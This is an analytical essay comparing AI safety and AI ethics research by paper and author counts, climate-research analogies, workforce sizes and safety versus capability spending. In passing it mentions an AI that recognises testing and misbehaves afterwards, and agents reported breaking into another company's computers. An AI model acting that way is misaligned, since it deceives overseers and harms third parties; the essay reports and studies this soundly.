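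Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly due to their definitions, which normally class a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics rather than safety. They therefore also examined the wording of each abstract, regardless of its class. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences.

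Their best evidence concerns harm that safety measures cause. Several papers found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English. Those papers present this as an ethical problem, but a filter that wrongly blocks some users is also a faulty safeguard. People who build safeguards therefore have good reason to read this research, even if they consider it outside their field.

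The counts are not enough to support the broader conclusion that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake. The definition of safety also excludes 949 papers on privacy and 190 on copyright and consent, which concern harms to people of every background. The number of people who could die and whether society could recover explain the line at least as well. The neglect is also not limited to safety research, since fewer than 2% of ethics papers name Black communities. Silva and Oduro respond to the point about size by arguing that a small and unrepresentative group decides which harms are large enough to count. They regard anti-Blackness as a continuation of slavery and colonialism, which were catastrophes by any measure of deaths.

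They make a similar point about the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most of these set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. But companies also deal with discrimination outside these frameworks. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven leading model series from 2022 to 2025 and found discrimination and hate speech among the main safety concerns from the beginning. Their search counted any discussion of a subject, so it can't show how much work the companies did. The frameworks matter because they can require a company to hold back a model, but few of them require this for discrimination.

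### Two communities, with many people in between

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched one of 216 safety or ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its share of safety keywords and scored each author based on all of that author's papers.

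| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links stay within one community, compared with about 50% if people chose their co-authors regardless of field. This separation is large, but the method exaggerates it, because co-authors share papers that determine their labels and so are likely to get the same label. Someone with only safety papers can't have written anything with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count for both. Links between the communities must therefore involve authors with papers in both fields, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to one side or the other.

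These mixed authors make up 51% of everyone with two or more papers, which is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate communities. Some may only have used a word from each list, such as "jailbreaking" in one abstract and "misinformation" in another, but others must work on both subjects. A headcount that puts every researcher in one field or the other would misclassify those who work on both.

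Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results this figure is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any co-author network depends on a few very well-connected people, so this result is little evidence of a pattern specific to safety and ethics.

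Co-authorship distances also show a fairly modest gap between the two fields. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close. The evidence for separation is solid, but describing the two fields as joined by a handful of brokers overstates it.

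### Problems the two fields share

Separate communities can still work on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and preprints. The near-equal totals reflect how they built the collection, not the relative size of the fields. They labelled the risks and remedies in each paper by hand and found considerable overlap, though researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research.

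| Shared problem | Ethics research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that affected people can act on | Finding and controlling mechanisms inside the model |
| Testing models | Whether outcomes are fair | Misuse, weak performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Governing AI | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Training data | Where data came from and who owns it | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
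| Human values | Whose values a system should follow | How a system can learn values from people |

The two fields connect most directly in research on human values, and hardly at all in research on technical robustness. For example, a safety researcher may develop a way to train a model on people's ratings. An ethicist will ask which people gave the ratings and what happens when they disagree, and the method isn't much use without answers to those questions.

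Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field. They class 95.4% of papers as "disengaged", but this label doesn't show that researchers refused to engage. A paper on fairness in lending would get it for never mentioning loss of control, which it has no reason to mention. Of the other 163 papers, 59 try to connect the fields, 72 mention both without combining them, and 32 reject the other field's approach outright. Only 1.5% of ethics papers are in this last group, about four times the rate for safety papers.

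The authors recommend that researchers cooperate on particular problems without first trying to merge their communities or settle their moral differences. This seems sensible, since much of the overlap already exists. Someone working on a shared problem may reduce both kinds of harm, whichever field a headcount puts them in.

### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

The dispute over which AI risks deserve attention became prominent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics fear that focusing on a dramatic but speculative danger takes money, talent and political attention away from people AI is already harming.

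In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of AI on people's rights. They say that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most heavily in today's decisions, attract "outsized resources", and point to $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety. They don't give a figure for research on present harms, so readers can't compare spending on the two.

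Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to how priorities are set. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people today. They accept that the two kinds of research could in theory inform each other, but they think this calculation is designed to override everything else. They say it also gives too little weight to slower routes to disaster. For instance, human rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They also think companies like the focus on superintelligence because it costs them nothing now.

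Even without counting future generations, however, a 1% chance that everyone alive today dies is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is about the 1%. Müller and Spielkamp object, correctly, that such probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened. But refusing to estimate the probability doesn't make it small, and anyone who sets the danger aside is also relying on a personal judgement.

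*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news about AI's existential risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms, in three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses did not consistently fall. All groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

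In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect. In the first, reading about existential risk made people think AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. If reading about existential risk does distract individuals from immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

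These experiments don't answer the critics' main complaint, which is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although people can worry about two problems at once, a legislative committee has limited time to deal with them.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the institutional argument into steps and find weaknesses. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also doubt that hype would make companies ignore present harms, since those harms can damage a company's brand. But they accept that executives who resist regulation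 while promising to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

The argument that the two fields draw on separate funds goes back at least to *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018). Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety because they cared about advanced AI, and would probably not have paid for research on algorithmic bias instead. She thought the two fields also drew on broadly separate groups of people, because someone who cares most about social justice is unlikely to choose to work on superintelligence. She did see a conflict over media attention, and would have been happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence altogether.

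The argument about donors still seems right for private money given to one cause. It is weaker for government grants and university posts, which could go to either field. Krakovna's argument about people also rested partly on AI safety being small in 2018, when she called the loss of talent to it negligible. AI safety now has as many conference papers as AI ethics and recruits from the same computer science departments.

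So far the papers show little sign that safety has displaced ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics kept roughly the same share of all accepted papers, between 5% and 7%, while safety's share rose from 0.5%. The ethics share did fall at the general conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. Some researchers there may have switched to safety, or these conferences may have grown fastest in other subjects. The counts rule out a collapse in ethics research, but they can't rule out some displacement, because nobody can observe how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety.

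### From papers to people

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of AI ethics researchers comparable to McAleese's count for AI safety. Roytburg and Miller's count of authors comes closest, but they define safety broadly. Only 27% of the papers met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. If the same were true of the safety-only authors, about 2,600 would remain, and ethics-only authors would outnumber them by nearly three to one over the whole period.

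A rough conversion for 2025 gives a more even result. The 1,213 ethics papers would represent about 1,100 FTEs under the same middle assumptions that gave about 1,200 for that year's safety papers. But ethics papers seem to have fewer authors, since Roytburg and Miller's data contain 2.5 ethics-only authors per ethics paper and 3.4 safety-only authors per safety paper. Adjusting for this lowers the ethics figure to about 800. These estimates are no more reliable than the guess that a typical author spends a quarter of the year on the subject, but they do not support the idea that ethics researchers at these conferences far outnumber safety researchers.

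The claim could still be true outside the conferences. Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who study AI often publish in journals and books, and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch may publish no research papers. Counting all these people would require a list of organisations like McAleese's and a decision about how to count people who work on both kinds of harm. At least 30 people would need checking against his list first, because it already counts the staff of the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute as working on AI safety.

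## The comparison with climate research

People who want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to stop arguing sometimes cite climate science as a model. One entrant in a 2022 contest for short arguments about AI safety wrote that some climate scientists study future ice-shelf collapses while others study today's disasters and spreading deserts, and that they don't fight over which subject matters more. The entrant wanted AI researchers to do the same, but then returned to the question of priority by adding that many experts think alignment deserves more attention for now because so little has gone into it.

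Others use climate research to argue about how AI researchers should divide their effort between present and future harms, or use the size of the climate workforce to show how few people work on AI safety. These comparisons all depend on claims about climate work that are often wrong or only partly right.

### Do climate researchers get along?

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes the climate field as even more united than the contest entry does. According to the essay, nobody founds an organisation just to fight sea-level rise or heat waves, because everyone recognises that greenhouse gases cause both. It recommends the same "big-tent approach" for AI.

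The climate movement has been less united than that. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, says adaptation was "close to a dirty word" for years. Adaptation means preparing for the effects of warming, and many campaigners thought this meant giving up on preventing it. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, but had changed his mind by 2008.

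Climate researchers also disagree about what their field should study. In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool object that the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion for climate research between 1990 and 2018, while the social sciences and humanities received only $4.6 billion. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that the field neglects the worst outcomes.

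These disputes may still be milder than the ones about AI, probably because climate scientists agree on the basic facts. Overland and Sovacool cite the finding that 97% of them accept the fundamentals of human-caused warming. AI researchers disagree about whether the larger danger exists at all.

### How climate money and research divide

The second comparison starts from the claim that climate researchers focus mostly on harms that are already happening. If so, AI researchers could reasonably do the same, or both fields could be making the same mistake. It is hard to find anyone who makes this argument in full. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* concludes that "our foremost concern" should be suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause. *Notes from the other existential risk* does draw a lesson from climate work, but it describes the opposite imbalance.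 It says that the climate movement spent too many years "treating the everyday as the lesser conversation", and that people who work on AI safety may be repeating the error.

Spending figures support the second account. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) tracked about $2 trillion of climate investment in 2024. Mitigation received $1,907 billion and adaptation $64 billion, a ratio of about 30 to 1.

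| What is divided | Mitigation | Adaptation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked climate investment, 2024 | 95% | 3% | 2% serves both |
| Developed countries' climate finance for poorer ones, 2024 | 64% | about 25% | 11% serves both |
| Research funding in a sample of 1,000 projects, 1990 to 2020 | 52% | 36% | 12% geoengineering |

The second row is based on figures from Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, and on the assumption that everything other than mitigation and mixed went to adaptation. The third row comes from *The Dynamics of Global Public Research Funding on Climate Change, Energy, Transport* (Sovacool, Daniels and Abbas, 2022), with the separate shares for energy, transport and industry combined into one figure for mitigation.

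Mitigation leads in every row, but its lead shrinks from 30 to 1 in investment to less than 2 to 1 in research. The investment total consists mostly of purchases, including $332 billion that households spent on electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Many of those buyers would otherwise have bought a petrol car or a gas boiler. The total also misses some adaptation, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a farmer's spending on a deeper well may never appear in the data.

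The research sample has its own problems. British recipients got 40% of its $2.2 billion, and the social sciences, arts and humanities got about 45%. In Overland and Sovacool's much larger set of 4.3 million grants, the social sciences and humanities got about a tenth of the climate money. The sample therefore probably overstates funding for subjects that social scientists like to study, possibly including adaptation.

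Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*, analysed 129,494 climate articles from 1990 to 2021. Most were about the physical science of climate or the impacts of climate change. Research on mitigation was "relatively limited, though growing", and the field has moved towards adaptation and mitigation since about 2016. However, the search looked mainly for climate terms in titles, so it would miss a paper on a cheaper battery if the title didn't mention climate. Counting such papers would raise mitigation's share.

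None of these sources divides the work into present and future harm, and the split between adaptation and mitigation matches that division only roughly. A town that builds a sea wall is usually planning for the next fifty years, and a study of impacts may concern last summer's drought or the harvests of 2080. Mitigation mainly addresses future harm, because most of the benefit of cutting emissions today comes decades later. If we count all mitigation as work on future harm, at least 95% of climate investment falls in that category, as does about half of the sampled research money.

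So climate spending does not go mainly to present harms, and it is unproven whether climate research does. This doesn't show that AI researchers should put 95% of their effort into preventing future harm, because much of the mitigation money reflects the falling price of clean technology. Someone who buys an electric car because it is cheap to run, for example, isn't judging how much future generations matter.

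### The worst cases

Climate research most resembles AI research in how little of it concerns the worst outcomes. Kemp and colleagues call climate catastrophe "relatively under-studied and poorly understood". They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They found no full study of how warming might cause such a catastrophe or human extinction, and the closest things to one were popular science books.

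They give several reasons for the gap. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C, so researchers study those levels. Climate scientists also prefer to "err on the side of least drama". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, works by consensus, which can reinforce that caution. Combinations of dangers are also harder to study, such as a cyclone that destroys the electricity grid just before a deadly heat wave.

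Kemp and other researchers had earlier counted how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming. They compared the mentions with the probability of each level if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a concentration that many scenarios without strong climate policy pass by 2100. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% and received less than 1%. In a later count, only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the latest (sixth) round of IPCC reports were above 2°C, whereas the first four rounds had covered higher and lower temperatures about equally. *Existential Change* concludes that the imbalance has, if anything, got worse.

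Critics reasonably object that these counts can miss research on high warming. Reports mention 1.5°C and 2°C so often because governments chose them as targets. Studies of impacts often use a very high emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which leads to about 4.3°C of warming by 2100, and they may name the scenario without giving a temperature. Mentions of RCP8.5 rose by roughly 10% between the fifth and sixth rounds. The probabilities were also out of date, since later estimates for extreme warming were lower.

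The reply holds for warming of 3°C to 4°C, which scientists have studied at length, but not for the rarest outcomes. One of the critics agreed that warming above 5°C was neglected. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about combined dangers, because researchers can assume 4.3°C of warming and still study only maize harvests. Research on how warming could cause whole societies to collapse seems to be missing.

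Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely such an outcome is. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, which summarizes a report vetted by 19 experts, gives a best guess of about 1 in 100,000 for the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe. Halstead struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. This suggests that climate researchers can spend most of their time on likelier outcomes without neglecting much risk of extinction. It doesn't refute Kemp and colleagues, since a quarter of humanity could die without the species losing its long-term prospects.

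That excuse works for AI researchers only if they also think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. A 10% chance is 10,000 times Halstead's best guess for climate change and 100 times his upper figure. The estimates for power-seeking AI from Joe Carlsmith's reviewers differed from one another by far more than either factor.

Climate scientists also know more about how likely extreme outcomes are. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C, and Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. That probability comes from physics, present-day measurements and the record of past climates. Nobody can derive the chance of losing control of AI in a similar way. Estimates of that chance are therefore less trustworthy, but research that could reduce the uncertainty is more valuable.

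### Do present and future AI harms share a cause?

An accurate account of climate research would still be a poor guide to AI if the two problems had different structures. Greenhouse gases worsen heat waves today and will worsen those of 2080 through the same physics. People dispute whether any similar link exists between a biased hiring tool and a future system that escapes human control.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* records an early exchange about the comparison. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had compared dismissing future AI risk because AI does harm today to dismissing the risk of famine in 2100 because climate change already causes wildfires. A reader objected that present and future climate change are "the same thing but accelerated", whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. Alexander agreed that an equation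 for parole decisions will never become superintelligent, but answered that the learning methods behind modern AI were becoming steadily more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master Go, chess and shogi.

The exchange took place in 2021, and events since then have supported Alexander's view. The same language model can now give a user a stereotyped answer and, when run as an agent, break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The reader's objection is now much weaker for general models, but it still applies to the simple scoring systems used for parole or welfare, which cause a good deal of today's harm and have little in common with a frontier model.

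In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan trace present and future AI harms to the same two root causes. Engineers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes organisations to deploy them without enough checks or accountability. As an example of the first cause, they describe a health system meant to give care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for need, and discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them. Brauner and Chan compare the two kinds of harm with climate change, where people must deal with air pollution and current disasters while also preventing worse weather later.

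The example has the form of an alignment failure, since the system pursued a measurable goal that differed from the intended one. But the remedy was probably a better measure of need, which would not help with a model that behaves well only during testing. The fields could share more of the work on the second root cause. An outside auditor with real access to a company's models could look for both discrimination and deception, and a law that made companies liable for harm would cover both.

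Second Thoughts proposes a simpler common cause, increasing AI capability, which is supposed to drive misinformation, job loss and loss of control just as greenhouse gases drive heat and drought. This fits misuse and job loss fairly well but fits errors badly, because many present harms come from systems that are not capable enough. Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. A more accurate system might have accused fewer of them. Slowing capability research could therefore reduce some AI harms while prolonging others, whereas cutting emissions helps limit nearly all climate harms.

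Climate change and AI risk may also differ in how much partial progress helps. Each tenth of a degree of warming makes the climate somewhat worse, so any reduction helps. Second Thoughts argues that the same holds for most AI risks, but not for loss of control, where there could be a threshold and nobody knows where it lies. Partial progress would be worth less if it left the world on the wrong side of such a threshold.

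Even a shared cause would not settle how to divide the work. Cutting emissions is too slow to keep a coastal town dry this decade, and the sea walls that could do so don't reduce emissions, so the two tasks need separate specialists even among people who accept the same physics. For AI, it matters more whether work on present harms also reduces future ones.

Noema's essay argues that researchers can lower existential risk at many "natural checkpoints" by solving tangible problems, without making extinction a priority. One of Alexander's readers similarly argued that fixing today's problems will teach people something about the long-term threat. Alexander largely agreed, but did not think that near-term work was enough. Researchers need to create small-scale versions of some future problems to study now, such as an AI that recognises when it is being tested and misbehaves only afterwards.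 They can study that behaviour easily in a laboratory, but would find it much harder if they first met it in a system as clever as they are.

Alexander's point about small-scale versions seems right, and the paper counts suggest that research on present harms doesn't automatically lead to work on scheming or control. That research has been a large field for years, yet very few conference papers are mainly about either topic.

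*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests another way to apply the climate comparison. It quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who want more "societal adaptation to advanced AI", because preventing dangerous systems gets harder as more developers can build them. On this reading, alignment corresponds to mitigation, and better defences against cyberattacks or engineered viruses correspond to adaptation. Both concern future dangers, so the long neglect of adaptation to climate change is a lesson about how to prepare for advanced AI, not a reason to put present harms ahead of future ones.

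### Green jobs and conservation staff

The third comparison is of workforce size. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 count compared its 1,100 people with 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in Britain in 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics, and with 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a passage in which 80,000 Hours compares its figure of a "few thousand people" with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single American conservation charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization.

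Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts the "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into climate mitigation with a community of alignment researchers who would fit "in a single conference hall". The dollar figure is too low, and the conference hall roughly matches McAleese's figure of 1,100 people, but an amount of money can't be compared directly with a number of people.

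Green jobs are a poor comparison because hardly any of them are research jobs. Most people in them install insulation, maintain wind turbines or do other practical work. Research is also a small share of climate spending. Overland and Sovacool's figures come to about $1.5 billion of climate research a year, less than a thousandth of climate investment in 2024. Their data cover only competitive grants and go back to 1990, but even ten times that amount would be under 1% of the 2024 investment.

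We can roughly estimate the number of climate researchers from the number of articles they publish. Khojasteh and colleagues found 57,351 articles for 2016 to 2021, or about 9,600 a year, and the number had been growing by 7.3% a year. If that growth continued, about 15,000 articles were published in 2025. Under the middle assumptions used to estimate 1,200 FTEs from 1,282 safety papers, that would imply about 14,000 FTEs in climate research. Those assumptions come partly from computer science, and climate research also needs people to run ships, satellites and weather stations, so the true number could easily be twice as high.

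| Compared with AI safety | Number | For each AI safety worker, if there are 1,100 | If there are 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy jobs worldwide | 16.2 million | 14,700 | 5,400 |
| British green jobs (FTEs) | 690,900 | 630 | 230 |
| Climate researchers (rough estimate, FTEs) | 14,000 | 13 | 5 |
| Nature Conservancy staff | 3,500 | 3 | 1.2 |

There are 630 times as many British green jobs as people working on AI safety, but only about 13 times as many climate researchers. The second figure understates the gap in research, because nearly half of the 1,100 people McAleese counts do non-technical work such as advocacy. There are about 23 climate researchers for each of his 604 technical staff. If all 1,100 are counted, AI safety would score 5.6 points higher than climate change for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale using British green jobs, but only 2.2 points higher using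 climate researchers.

The gap is much smaller with a broader definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 45,000 AI safety articles over six years, while Khojasteh and colleagues found 57,351 climate articles over a slightly earlier six-year period. Most of the articles in both counts have little to do with catastrophe.

Green jobs are still a fair measure for some purposes. Fitting a heat pump cuts emissions, so someone choosing between careers in climate and AI should count installers when judging how much effort climate change already gets. An equally broad count for AI would go beyond dedicated safety organisations to include content moderators, security engineers who protect models from theft, and staff who check that companies follow AI laws. Most of these workers are missing from McAleese's lists.

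Comparisons with single organisations are vivid but weak. The Nature Conservancy protects land and water as well as working on the climate, so only some of its roughly 3,500 staff count as climate workers. Comparing its staff with that of the UK AI Security Institute, the largest body on McAleese's lists, shows AI safety's lack of large institutions more clearly than a comparison with the whole field. The Institute has 75 FTEs, so The Nature Conservancy is nearly 50 times larger.

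The two problems also need different amounts of labour. Second Thoughts points out that mitigating climate change means rebuilding much of the world's machinery at a cost of many trillions of dollars, and expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount in comparison. Every house needs its own heat pump and someone to fit it, but a company that finds a safer way to train a model can apply it once and then copy the model. New models may need new methods, and somebody has to check that those methods work, but even solving AI safety completely might never take as many people as Britain's green industries employ now.

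## Money for safety and money for capability

The gap between AI safety and capability work is largest when measured in dollars. One estimate of the ratio of capability to safety spending, usually credited to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is 10,000 to 1. Other ways of making the comparison are at least as defensible and give about 2,000 to 1, 50 to 1 or even 16 to 1.

### Where 10,000 to 1 comes from

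Russell's figure is known mainly second-hand. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference article last updated in December 2025, credits Russell with it but gives no date. Its next line seems to give the two amounts behind the figure: companies spend over $100 billion on building AGI, while public-sector safety research gets about $10 million.

These two amounts shouldn't be compared as a ratio, because the first is private money and the second leaves out all private money, including charitable grants and companies' own spending on safety. Even for public money, $10 million is low. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which compares spending on AI risk with military spending, gives that figure as the budget of the American government's AI safety institute alone. Russell may have had only the United States in mind.

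*Safety Research & Resources* also estimates safety funding from all sources at $250 million to $400 million a year. Compared with the same $100 billion, that is a ratio of between 1:400 and 1:250, but the article's summary repeats "1:10,000 or worse".

Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a 2026 podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes a different ratio to Russell, 2,000 to 1. Russell (2024) gave no ratio in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, but called for a research institute "of truly global scale and funding levels" and for companies that build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's AI companies.

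Older estimates were much lower. *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* quotes a remark from about 2017 that AI research got roughly 100 times as much funding as AI safety research. Both sides of that comparison are research funding. 80,000 Hours later estimated that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went towards making AI more capable. If "billions" meant $5 billion, that ratio was also about 100 to 1.

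### Donors and governments

Coefficient Giving has long been the largest donor. *Safety Research & Resources* estimates its grants at about $10 million a year and rates the estimate highly reliable, but it must be several times too low. At that rate, giving away the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch cites would have taken 34 years, but the funder only began making such grants around 2015. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research proposals.

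Coefficient Giving's yearly totals fluctuate because it often pays for several years at once. For example, its $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years. Adding up the totals of different funds also counts some money twice, since about half the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, comes from Coefficient Giving.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) puts spending across the field at just over $100 million in 2024. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* gives a range of $100 million to $200 million. *Safety Research & Resources* gives a growth rate of 25% a year for safety funding. If the 2024 figure was mostly donations, and donations have grown at that rate since, donors are spending about $160 million in 2026.

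The same article puts government spending at about $160 million a year. This appears to be the sum of three entries in its table, $10 million for the American institute, $100 million for the British one and $50 million for the Canadian one. But not all of these are annual budgets. The Canadian figure is in Canadian dollars and covers five years. The British institute's £360 million must also cover several years, and if it covers five, it comes to about $95 million a year. Adding $10 million for the American institute and about $7 million for the Canadian one gives a total of roughly $110 million a year. This total excludes the more than €100 million the article lists for carrying out the EU's AI Act, because the Act deals with far more than catastrophic risk.

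Donors and governments together therefore provide about $270 million a year. McAleese's list has about 1,000 people outside the big AI companies, so this is about $270,000 per person, a plausible cost for one researcher with overheads and a little computing. The estimate could easily be off by half but is very unlikely to be off by a factor of ten.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, could make this estimate obsolete by itself. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, with no timetable and no stated split between the two. If a fifth of the money went to safety over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, nearly twice what all the other donors and governments provide. But the commitment may not turn into grants, and resilience could mean protecting hospitals' computers, for example, which counts as AI safety only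 under a wide definition.

### Computing power inside the companies

AI companies mostly don't disclose what they spend on safety, in part because safety work is hard to separate from product work. The few figures they have given are about computing power.

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

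The team did not last long enough for this to matter. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026). Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune at the time that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

Anthropic has published a more useful number, because it describes what happened rather than what the company intended. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Research that AI carried out itself used about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their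 computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

One week is a small sample, and a large training run starting or finishing that week could have changed the share a lot. The company also chose what to count as safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more trustworthy. It also expects that the figures would change if the companies agreed to slow down together.

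The 6% can be turned into dollars with one assumption. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or about $17.9 billion at an annual rate. Presumably some of that served customers and some went to research. The annual cost of safety computing is then

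safety computing = $17.9 billion × *r* × 6%

where *r* is the share that went to research. If *r* is a half, Anthropic spends about $540 million a year on computing for safety. If *r* is a quarter, it spends about $270 million, and if it is three quarters, about $800 million. So even the low case matches everything that donors and governments give the whole field. Estimates that count only grants and public budgets may be missing most of the money.

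In its most recent disclosure, in August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The disclosure came after OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training. For every $10 billion of computing that it monitors this way, OpenAI would spend another $2 billion on monitoring. This is safety spending, but it pays for guarding models, not for learning how to build safer ones. It has little to do with the 20% share that the Superalignment team was supposed to get.

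### The ratio under a narrow and a wide definition

On the capability side, analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Most of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than $81 billion. That would cover 300 years of donor and government spending on safety. But this is the amount raised rather than spent, and Mowshowitz estimates that before the sale Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had already raised.

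The sale is easy to confuse with a nearly identical sum in Anthropic's prospectus, a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, cautioned that the loss needed explaining. Mowshowitz attributes it to the rising share price, which forced Anthropic to revalue notes that investors would convert into shares. The company's cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. Counting the loss as spending on capability would therefore treat an accounting adjustment as money spent.

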